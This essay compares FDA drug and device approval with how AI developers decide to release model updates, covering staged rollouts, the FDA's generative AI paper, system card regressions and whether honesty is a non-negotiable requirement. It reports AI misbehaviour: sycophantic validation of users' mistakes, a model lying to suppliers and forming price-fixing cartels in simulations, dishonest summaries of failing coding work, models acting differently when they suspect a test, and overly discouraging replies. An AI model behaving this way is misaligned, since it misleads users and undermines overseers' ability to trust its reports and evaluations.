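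A staged release reduces the number of people harmed before a problem is detected. If a harm affects one user in a million each week and takes four weeks to detect, an immediate release to 1.2 billion people harms 4,800 of them. Releasing the update first to 1% of users harms 48, which should still be enough cases to notice if the harm rarely happens otherwise. If none of those 12 million users is harmed in the first week, the rate is probably below 1 in 4 million a week.

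Monitoring and withdrawal depend on someone counting the cases of harm. Drug regulators pool reports from hospitals and manufacturers, so they can connect three cases of PML, a rare brain infection, in three different cities. Chatbots have no such shared reporting system. Each company uses its own definitions and decides what to publish, and the volunteer-run AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports. If several companies' models share a fault, each company could see only a few odd cases and miss the pattern.

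Rollback can also take longer than expected when a fault is hard to notice. OpenAI needed only a day to restore the old model in April 2025 because it had already recognised the problem, which users had made easy to spot by posting absurd examples online. A subtler fault might go unnoticed for months, as the danger of rofecoxib did for years, and by then users and businesses may depend on the new version.

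### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the FDA's device centre, asks whether monitoring after release could make up for some of the evidence missing beforehand. It covers devices that can generate text or other open-ended output. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to a government spokesperson, none that used generative AI. General chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit.

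The paper rates the risk of each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
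| Informs and directs | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing a drug without a clinician |

The second axis can matter more than the first. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The FDA would also judge a device over realistic conversations, because a chat can begin with general facts and end with instructions to the patient. A general chatbot could give advice across most of this grid in one evening, which again makes it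 hard to assign an update a single risk level.

The FDA is considering *competency testing* before release, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The device would first go through standard tests, which the FDA compares to exams, and then through clinical confirmation. That second stage might involve running the device silently alongside real care, having clinicians judge its answers or, in some cases, conducting a randomised trial. Innolitics lists ten elements for the tests, including whether the device avoids over-reassuring patients, whether it is falsely confident, and how it responds to emotional manipulation. Refusing too often also counts as a failure. The over-reassurance test is similar to the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

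The FDA wants to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. As the law firm WSGR explains, instructions, safeguards and the user interface can change how a device performs. Testing the finished product seems right for chatbots too, since OpenAI staff attributed part of GPT-4o's behaviour to its system message.

Many device makers will build on another company's model, and that company may not want to show them how the model works. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary *foundation model device master files*. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from and how the developer will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that device makers would still have to demonstrate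 safety and effectiveness themselves.

The most disputed idea is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. Manufacturers could repeat the original tests on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Manufacturers could also watch for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or components change. Change control plans, in which the FDA approves specified changes in advance, could govern some updates.

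If clinicians read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and see nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. For a device with a million conversations a week, that would be up to 1,000 dangerous ones. Sampling is good for finding common faults, but finding rare ones requires an automatic search of all conversations, with clinicians checking the results. The FDA asks whether AI systems could help with the monitoring and how to evaluate them.

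### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics makes the most forceful case for requiring less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the device and its users change, and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work, but the argument has merit for products that change often.

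Some people outside the industry also welcomed the emphasis on monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were still looser than they should be. She said vendors were responsible for keeping their products working well but did not always do so. Her comments support stricter monitoring, but not necessarily accepting weaker evidence before release.

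Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical. She points out that the device centre's earlier benefit-risk guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the centre has been reluctant to accept this. The new monitoring requirements may also need new legal powers. Her most serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should define what a generative device is supposed to do. Without that, they have no sound basis for deciding which monitoring results count as a failure.

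The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It fears a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to very different requirements. It also objects to treating functions for patients as riskier by default, and to the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. The FDA is considering a higher rating for patients because it thinks they are less able than professionals to judge whether an answer is reliable. The debugging experiment, in which most novices failed to notice that a chatbot was endorsing their mistakes, suggests the FDA's concern is justified.

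Other critics think the paper covers too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

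Monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it, so relying on it makes most sense when no practical test could remove the uncertainty before release. This is the case for a one-in-a-million harm, and the argument for release is stronger if the developer starts with a small share of users, decides in advance what would trigger a rollback, and can undo the damage. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified, because its sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days and a practical test could have found it before release.

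## Who does the weighing

Someone has to choose the margins and weights for the decision to release, and the trigger for a rollback. For an AI update, that person usually works for the company that wants to release it. Drug companies gradually lost this power over their own products, starting in 1938. The system that replaced company control also has faults, and its critics disagree about whether it is too strict or too lenient.

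### What the FDA took over from drug companies

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a strep throat drug, mainly for children. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 shipments went out. Nobody had tested whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Massengill's checks could show whether children would swallow the medicine, much as OpenAI's A/B test could show whether people liked the GPT-4o update.

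In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required both trials of effectiveness and the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold.

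The burden of proof is therefore on the company. If it hasn't adequately studied a serious risk, the FDA can refuse the drug without proving that the risk is real. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to produce results from sycophancy tests before releasing the GPT-4o update, and the testers who felt uneasy about the model could have justified a delay without numbers.

Drug companies also commit to a trial design before they see the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers it a strength of the FDA that developers test their products under a protocol agreed with the agency. Companies usually discuss the design of their phase 3 trials with reviewers and can ask for a written agreement on the endpoints and analysis. They then can't easily replace a disappointing endpoint with a better-looking one once the results are in.

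The FDA then receives the data on individual patients and does its own analysis, which is how one of its statisticians could dispute the evidence for aducanumab. An FDA official makes the decision. The agency publishes its reasons for approving a drug, but until 2025, when it began publishing its rejection letters, outsiders usually had to rely on the company's account of why it had rejected one.

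### Pressures on the FDA

The FDA is not fully independent of the companies it regulates, whose fees cover about two thirds of its spending on human drugs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, discussed these fees in a memo based on a conversation among experts on the FDA and AI. The institute acknowledges that the fees give the agency enough money for its reviews, but it thinks that having to submit budgets regularly to the companies significantly weakens the agency's power.

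Patients also put pressure on the agency. In 2016 the FDA was reviewing eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and eventually kills them. The main study had 12 patients. Families filled the public meeting and pleaded for approval. The agency's reviewers and most of its outside advisers thought the evidence was inadequate, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved the drug. The public knows about the dispute because the FDA released its officials' memos about it.

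Other critics think the FDA refuses or delays too much. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, argues that this happens because some victims are more visible than others. Newspapers can find the people killed by a harmful drug and blame the FDA for approving it, but those who die because the agency held back a good drug are in an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious.

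This is a plausible account of the incentives, but the victims of approved drugs can be invisible too. Most people who had a heart attack because of rofecoxib could not have known that the drug caused it. And the boys who wanted eteplirsen were highly visible. The FDA is probably most cautious about drugs for patients who are not organised, and least cautious when identifiable people with a fatal disease are present.

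An AI company that makes its own release decisions is likely to release updates too quickly, whereas critics say the FDA is too slow. The company soon sees the effects of a delayed launch in its sales and in news about competitors, but none of its figures show when someone leaves a job on a chatbot's advice.

### Calculating how strict approval should be

The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass a trial by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the chance that would minimise the total harm to patients from wrong decisions.

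The method is set out in an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. They assume that a new drug either works or has only side effects, and that both are equally likely. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected cost of the decision is

½ × *N* × (*c*₁ × α + *c*₂ × β)

where *N* is the number of patients with the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting one that works. The cost per patient is *c*₁ for a wrong approval and *c*₂ for a wrong rejection. In a trial of a given size, a stricter test lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but it gives more participants an inferior treatment and makes everyone else wait longer for a drug that works, so the full model includes these costs as well.

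To estimate *c*₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo used 2010 American data on the harm each disease does. They added the deaths it caused to the years people lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better. The same calculation for injuries caused by medical treatment gives 0.07, which they used as *c*₁ for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one, but for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

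Their results for six of the 25 diseases they studied were:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Patients in each trial group | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
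| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this standard, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient for milder ones.

The exact figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all new drugs work. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best α would be 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. If only 30% worked, the formula would give about 19% for a trial of the same size. That is still several times the usual threshold, so the main conclusion about pancreatic cancer is less sensitive to this assumption than the exact figures are. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although a regulator would know more about the side effects of the actual drug under review.

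Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate the harm from both kinds of error, and that doctors, companies and others could join it. But they would leave the final decision to FDA officials alone, so that no group could manipulate the system. The agency has so far moved only a little in their direction. In January 2026 it published guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, expresses some disappointment that the first approach in the guidance still sets the standard by the rate of false approvals.

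The same reasoning suggests a strict standard for most AI updates. If a developer wrongly holds back a good update, its users keep the old version for a few more weeks, which harms most of them far less than untreated prostate cancer would. The exception is an update that repairs a dangerous fault. If the current version is validating people's delusions, every week of delay does serious harm, so the developer should accept weaker evidence that the replacement is better.

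### How AI developers decide now

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has sections on factual hallucinations, misleading users and MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things it believes are false. OpenAI has published a sycophancy score since it released GPT-5 in August 2025, when it reported a fall from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model.

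Anthropic has also disclosed regressions in models it then released. It described the model behind Fable 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The model was more likely to follow the deploying company's instructions to say something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. It also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. But it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, and it was better at coding and professional work.

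Other Anthropic models show similarly mixed results. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, compares it mainly with Opus 5.

| Model | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Hallucination, sycophancy | Discouraging replies |
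| Fable 5.1 | False claims of finished work, coding | Honesty under pressure |
| Opus 5.5 | Conversations about biological weapons, coding | Conversations about surveillance and influence operations |

Anthropic released all three. Instructions can reduce some regressions. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 also gave undesirable responses to harmful requests made in a single message somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chatbot improved how the model handled them.

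Google has also released models with known regressions. In spring 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than its predecessor on text safety. That result concerned replies that broke Google's safety rules, not honesty.

Anthropic published the regression, which is an improvement on the GPT-4o update, where users had to discover the fault. Its summary of the Fable 5.1 results still doesn't state how large a drop in the model's honesty the company would accept, or why the gains were worth the loss. Readers get much of the evidence an FDA reviewer would put in a benefit-risk table, but little of the reasoning.

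Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risks. In his view, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides more or less by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks it usually decides well, but he wants to know in advance what result would change its decision.

Outside tests sometimes add to the company's account. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that the testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, run simulated businesses. Fable 5 lied to suppliers about having competing quotes, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Figures from Anthropic's system card, reported by the digital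 agency Digital Applied (2026), also show a small regression in how honestly the models described their own coding work. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Opus 4.8 gave a dishonest summary 3.7% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Mythos 5 6.0%. The older Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time.

A model may recognise that its honesty is being tested and behave differently, whereas a pill works the same way in a trial as it does at home. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that, in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour tests, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post credits Anthropic with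 measuring this but objects that the company gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If models behave more honestly when they suspect a test, the published rates of dishonesty are too low.

#### Who can stop a launch

Anthropic held back a model in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access on June 12 after a US government export-control directive. It later restored access.

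There is no comparable public example from 2026 of a developer stopping a launch over honesty or sycophancy. Such cases may still occur, but outsiders would rarely hear of them because a developer has little reason to publish a system card for a model it decided not to release.

Formal sign-off procedures also focus on catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 versions of the companies' safety policies, Anthropic's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on severe risks. OpenAI's leaders decided after receiving advice from an internal safety group, and Google DeepMind left approval to its own governance bodies. None of these policies set out a similar procedure for deciding whether a model was too sycophantic. Anthropic says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but it ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 itself.

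### Proposals for outside approval

Several researchers have asked whether a public authority should make these decisions instead. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A company would need a permit before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

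The proposal argues mainly that approval forces a company to reveal what it knows while the regulator can still refuse. It also cites aviation's safety record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024. But that count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had approved the plane as a new version of an older one and had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. An AI regulator that relied on developers to check their own updates could make the same mistake.

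*Certified Safe* acknowledges five difficulties. Companies might use unapproved models internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to test them. The approval process could slow American companies down, and computing power may be a poor way to decide which models need approval. Relying on computing power would be a particular problem for updates, because a small change to the rewards in training, like the one in the GPT-4o update, uses little of it but can change how a model treats hundreds of millions of people.

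Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for the most advanced models. The product is hard to define because developers, the companies that build on their models, and users all affect what a model does. Some of the dangers are too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities, and they can spread from one system to others, unlike a drug's side effects. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

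Their objections are weaker for the faults that matter most here, because a developer can count how often a model endorses a user's mistake, while nobody can say how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Defining the product is still difficult, because a system prompt or a memory feature can make an approved model more sycophantic.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute disagree about where approval should apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, wants a regulator to approve the underlying model because its faults can spread to every product built on it. It would also require third-party audits. The AI Now Institute calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks FDA-style methods work best for particular applications, and that it may be impossible to list in advance every harm a general model could cause.

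AI Now's memo adds that regulators should demand evidence of benefits as well as harms, and shouldn't measure benefits mainly by profit or growth. It also notes that, besides doctors, insurers guard against poor drugs because they can refuse to pay for them. The discussion's participants did not always agree, so the memo is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of a consensus.

The two institutes also differ on how to fund the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees, but AI Now's criticism of the FDA suggests these could make the regulator too dependent on the companies. A tax that went into the general budget would avoid this, but politicians could then underfund the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute also worries that copying the FDA could make compliance so expensive that only large companies could afford it, and that a regulator would have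 to rely on the industry for expertise.

Opponents of approval mostly object to the delay. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing in 2023, and *Certified Safe* lists him among the advocates of approval. But in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. His company would have to apply for that approval, but the concern about timing is reasonable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 in November. A review of Fable 5 lasting 6 to 10 months, the FDA's usual period for a drug, would have ended after two successors were ready for release.

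For small updates, a regulator could avoid much of this delay by approving limits on changes in advance, much as the FDA does with change control plans. The limits would have to cover behaviour as well as computing power, or an update that made a model more sycophantic would not trigger a review.

### What the new state laws cover

No US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general chatbot. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but those laws rely mainly on disclosure.

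California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

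Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

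Ordinary sycophancy falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and the other two laws also focus on severe harm. Even if a flattering chatbot led thousands of people to make bad decisions, each would be a separate event. SB 53 does require a developer to report some deception by a model, such as lying to the developer to get around its controls, but not deceiving a user about a business plan. The developer must report the deception only if it happens outside a test and substantially increases catastrophic risk.

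For now, the developer decides how much sycophancy to accept in an update, though some state laws address related harms. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already violate state law, and asked for independent audits to look for them. The warning relied on general laws, such as consumer protection laws, which usually apply only after someone has been harmed.

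### What a developer could do without a regulator

A developer could copy much of the FDA's procedure voluntarily. It could set its margins for honesty and sycophancy before testing and deposit them with an outside auditor, so that nobody could quietly change them after seeing the results. For Fable 5.1, the margins would have included the largest acceptable increase in how often the model asserted falsehoods under pressure. If the results exceeded a margin, the developer could still release the model, but it would have to admit that it was making an exception.

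The person who decides whether to release an update should work outside the product team, and their pay shouldn't depend on the launch. They also need the raw test results and a budget to run their own tests, because otherwise they can judge only what the product team chooses to show them. The burden of proof should be on the product team. If it hasn't tested the update for sycophancy, for example, the old version should stay in place until it has.

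An employee in this position is still less independent than an FDA official. The chief executive can overrule or replace them, and they know that a long delay could hurt colleagues and the share price. The company could let an outside evaluator publish an opinion on each release without its permission. That wouldn't stop a bad update, but it would make overruling the evaluator embarrassing, much as published memos did when the FDA overruled its own reviewers to approve eteplirsen.

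Finally, the developer should publish its reasons, including any disagreement among its staff and, where safe, the updates it rejected. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows that publication can change a decision. The company had built in a safeguard that made the model less effective at some AI research without telling users. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the system card passage that disclosed this and describes how researchers' criticism led Anthropic to back down. Anthropic (2026) recorded a change to the safeguard on June 11, two days after the launch. But the episode also damaged trust, and when Fable 5.2 came out in November, some users accused it of secretly sabotaging their projects.

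Voluntary rules are easy to abandon when a competitor releases a better model. A large developer could make its limits on sycophancy harder to drop by including them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, although it is unclear whether a court would fine a developer for breaking a promise that the law doesn't require.

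## Requirements that regulators do not trade off, and whether honesty is one

A drug company must meet some FDA requirements no matter how large its drug's benefits are. If it invents trial data, for example, it can't excuse this by pointing to the lives the drug might save. If honesty is a requirement of this kind for AI models, a developer shouldn't accept any loss of honesty in exchange for better code, and it doesn't need a break-even weight between correct answers and confident errors.

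### What a large benefit cannot replace

For a serious disease with few or no treatments, the FDA may accept greater risks and smaller trials. The company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works, even if patients would take it without that evidence. But officials judge what counts as substantial, and they can be generous, as when the FDA approved eteplirsen after a main study of 12 patients. For devices, the FDA requires "valid scientific evidence", which can include well-documented case histories as well as controlled trials.

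American law bars companies from shipping a drug or device whose labelling is false or misleading "in any particular", with no exception for products that do more good than harm. Leaving out an important fact can make a label misleading. A company can break this law without intending to mislead anyone. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the head of a drug company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, even though prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew anything was wrong.

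Trial data must be reliable. In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some generic drug makers had secretly tested a brand-name drug in place of their own. Under a policy that followed in 1991, the FDA can stop reviewing a company's applications until the agency has established that the data are sound. But it doesn't reject every product with some false data. In 2019, soon after approving Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies, the FDA learned that the manufacturer's application contained manipulated results from animal tests. It left the therapy on the market because it still trusted the human trials.

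Volunteers in a trial must normally give informed consent, after researchers have told them about the foreseeable risks, the alternatives and their right to leave. The exceptions are narrow:

- A doctor may give an experimental treatment to a dying patient who can't communicate, if there is no time to reach a representative and no accepted treatment is as likely to save the patient. A second doctor from outside the study normally has to agree.
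- Researchers may run trials in emergencies after consulting the local community. The RAMPART trial of seizure drugs used this exception because people in a prolonged seizure can't consent.
- Ethics boards may waive consent for some studies with minimal risk.
- The president may waive it for military personnel in certain operations.

A large expected benefit to future patients is not enough for an exception.

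Officials need sound evidence, labels and data before they can weigh benefits against risks. If they can't trust a trial, they don't know the size of the benefit, so giving it a larger weight won't help. Consent is required for a different reason, to protect patients' right to decide what is done to them. In 1963 the cancer researcher Chester Southam arranged for doctors in Brooklyn to inject 22 elderly patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. None of the patients appears to have developed cancer from the injections, but New York's authorities still disciplined Southam because he had made the patients' decision for them.

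The FDA's consent rules don't cover ordinary product tests, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. Companies generally rely on their terms of service instead. Those terms are a weak basis for testing a version the developer already suspects of deceiving people.

### The Delaney clause and Red No. 3

Congress adopted the Delaney clause for food additives in 1958 and for colour additives in 1960. It requires the FDA to treat an additive that people swallow as unsafe if the additive causes cancer in humans or animals, whatever the dose. In 1987 the FDA argued in court that it could allow a colour additive with a trivial cancer risk. The court disagreed, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

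The FDA used the clause in January 2025 to ban Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Its order, *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), relies on two studies in which male rats that ate large amounts of the dye developed thyroid tumours. The dye raised a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than people are. Researchers found no cancer from the dye in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The highest daily dose that had no such effect on the male rats' thyroids was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about 143 times the 0.25 milligrams per kilogram that the FDA estimates people consume at most. (The order gives the margin as 210, which doesn't match these figures.)

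The FDA concluded that the dye met its general safety standard for colours, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", but that it had to ban the dye anyway. It refused a request to consult an advisory committee because applying the clause required no scientific judgment. The FDA (2025) told the public that the available science did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. Manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to remove it from food and until January 18, 2028 for drugs that people swallow, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

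Critics of the clause object that it ignores the size of the risk. Several commenters on the petition argued that the rat tumours were weak evidence of a risk to humans, and one pointed out that a ban would hardly reduce the danger to the public. The FDA largely agreed with them about the science. When it approves drugs, the FDA does weigh the size of the risk. It approves tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that can cause uterine cancer, because the benefit outweighs that risk for the women who need it. But if a manufacturer coloured the tablets with Red No. 3, the dye would be illegal from 2028, however small its risk.

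A rigid rule is easier to defend when the benefit is trivial and nobody can estimate the risk well. Both were true of food dyes in 1960, when scientists had little basis for calling any dose of a carcinogen safe. A rigid rule also gives manufacturers less to argue about. But regulators still have to enforce it, and they can be slow. The FDA decided in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in male rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year. It didn't revoke the approval for food until 2025, after campaign groups petitioned it in 2022.

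If an AI developer blocked every update that measurably reduced honesty, its rule would resemble the Delaney clause. Like that clause, it would get stricter as testing improved, because with enough prompts a developer can detect a difference far too small to matter.

### Four kinds of false answer

Whether a developer should trade off honesty depends partly on the kind of false answer involved. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to use eye drops that should have been thrown away two months ago.

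| Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|
| False belief | Says yes, because the texts it learned from contained this mistake |
| Overconfident guess | Has no reliable information, but says yes without expressing any doubt |
| Flattery | Says no when asked neutrally, but yes to a user who already thinks the drops are fine |
| Deliberate deception | Notes in its written reasoning that the drops are out of date, but tells a shop's customer that they are fine because the shop wants to sell them |

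A model that gives bad advice because of a false belief has made an error but isn't dishonest, because its answer matches the information available to it. The user gets the same bad advice as they would from a model that deceived them deliberately. "Deliberate" doesn't have to mean that the model is conscious. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first asks a model a factual question neutrally to establish its "belief", then asks again in a situation that rewards a different answer. It counts the model as deceptive if the model's reasoning still matches the belief but its final answer contradicts it.

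Researchers don't always keep these categories apart. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions a paper that changed "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise popular tests of deception, including MASK, for relying on role-play. A model that lies in such a test may be following the instructions for its role. This makes the test a poor guide to what the model does without such instructions, though it matters less to a customer with old eye drops, who is misinformed either way.

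### The case for weighing honesty

False statements differ greatly in how much harm they do. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a wrong film release date may only spoil a quiz. A rule that treated both errors alike would have the same fault as the Delaney clause, and a developer following it might spend months correcting film release dates.

Every useful model makes some false statements. Even the cautious Gemini 4 Argon gave about two wrong answers per 100 questions. A ban on false statements would therefore block every release, except perhaps of a model that refused to answer anything. A ban on any increase in false statements would still block many updates that made people better informed overall. For example, if Anthropic had rejected Fable 5.1 for being less honest under pressure, its users would have kept older models that more often falsely claimed to have finished a task.

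This argument is convincing for false beliefs and mostly convincing for guesses. It is weaker for deliberate deception, because a model can be useful without contradicting its own reasoning to mislead someone. Developers can't yet prevent such deception completely, but a limit on it wouldn't force them to release a model that says nothing.

### Honesty as a truthful label

The comparison with labelling is probably the best argument for making honesty a fixed requirement. Patients and doctors rely on a drug label that the company wrote and the FDA checked. Chatbot users have the developer's published documents, but they often learn about a model's limits by asking the model itself whether it is sure, where it found a figure, or whether the program it wrote passed its tests.

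Suppose an update makes more coding errors but reports them accurately. A programmer can fix the errors or go back to the old version. If the update instead makes fewer errors but reports failed tests as passed, the programmer may not find out until the program breaks. The same number of errors does more harm when users don't know about them, and users can't adjust their trust in the model if it misreports its own work. Flattery causes a similar problem for the developer, because it corrupts the user ratings that a release decision may depend on.

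The label argument covers only false statements that mislead users about the model's reliability. A mistaken claim about the French Revolution doesn't qualify unless the model also says that it has checked the fact. Overconfident guesses qualify because expressing certainty is a kind of label on the answer. The argument also covers flattery when someone has asked for an assessment, such as whether a business plan is sound. A compliment on a user's birthday poem matters much less.

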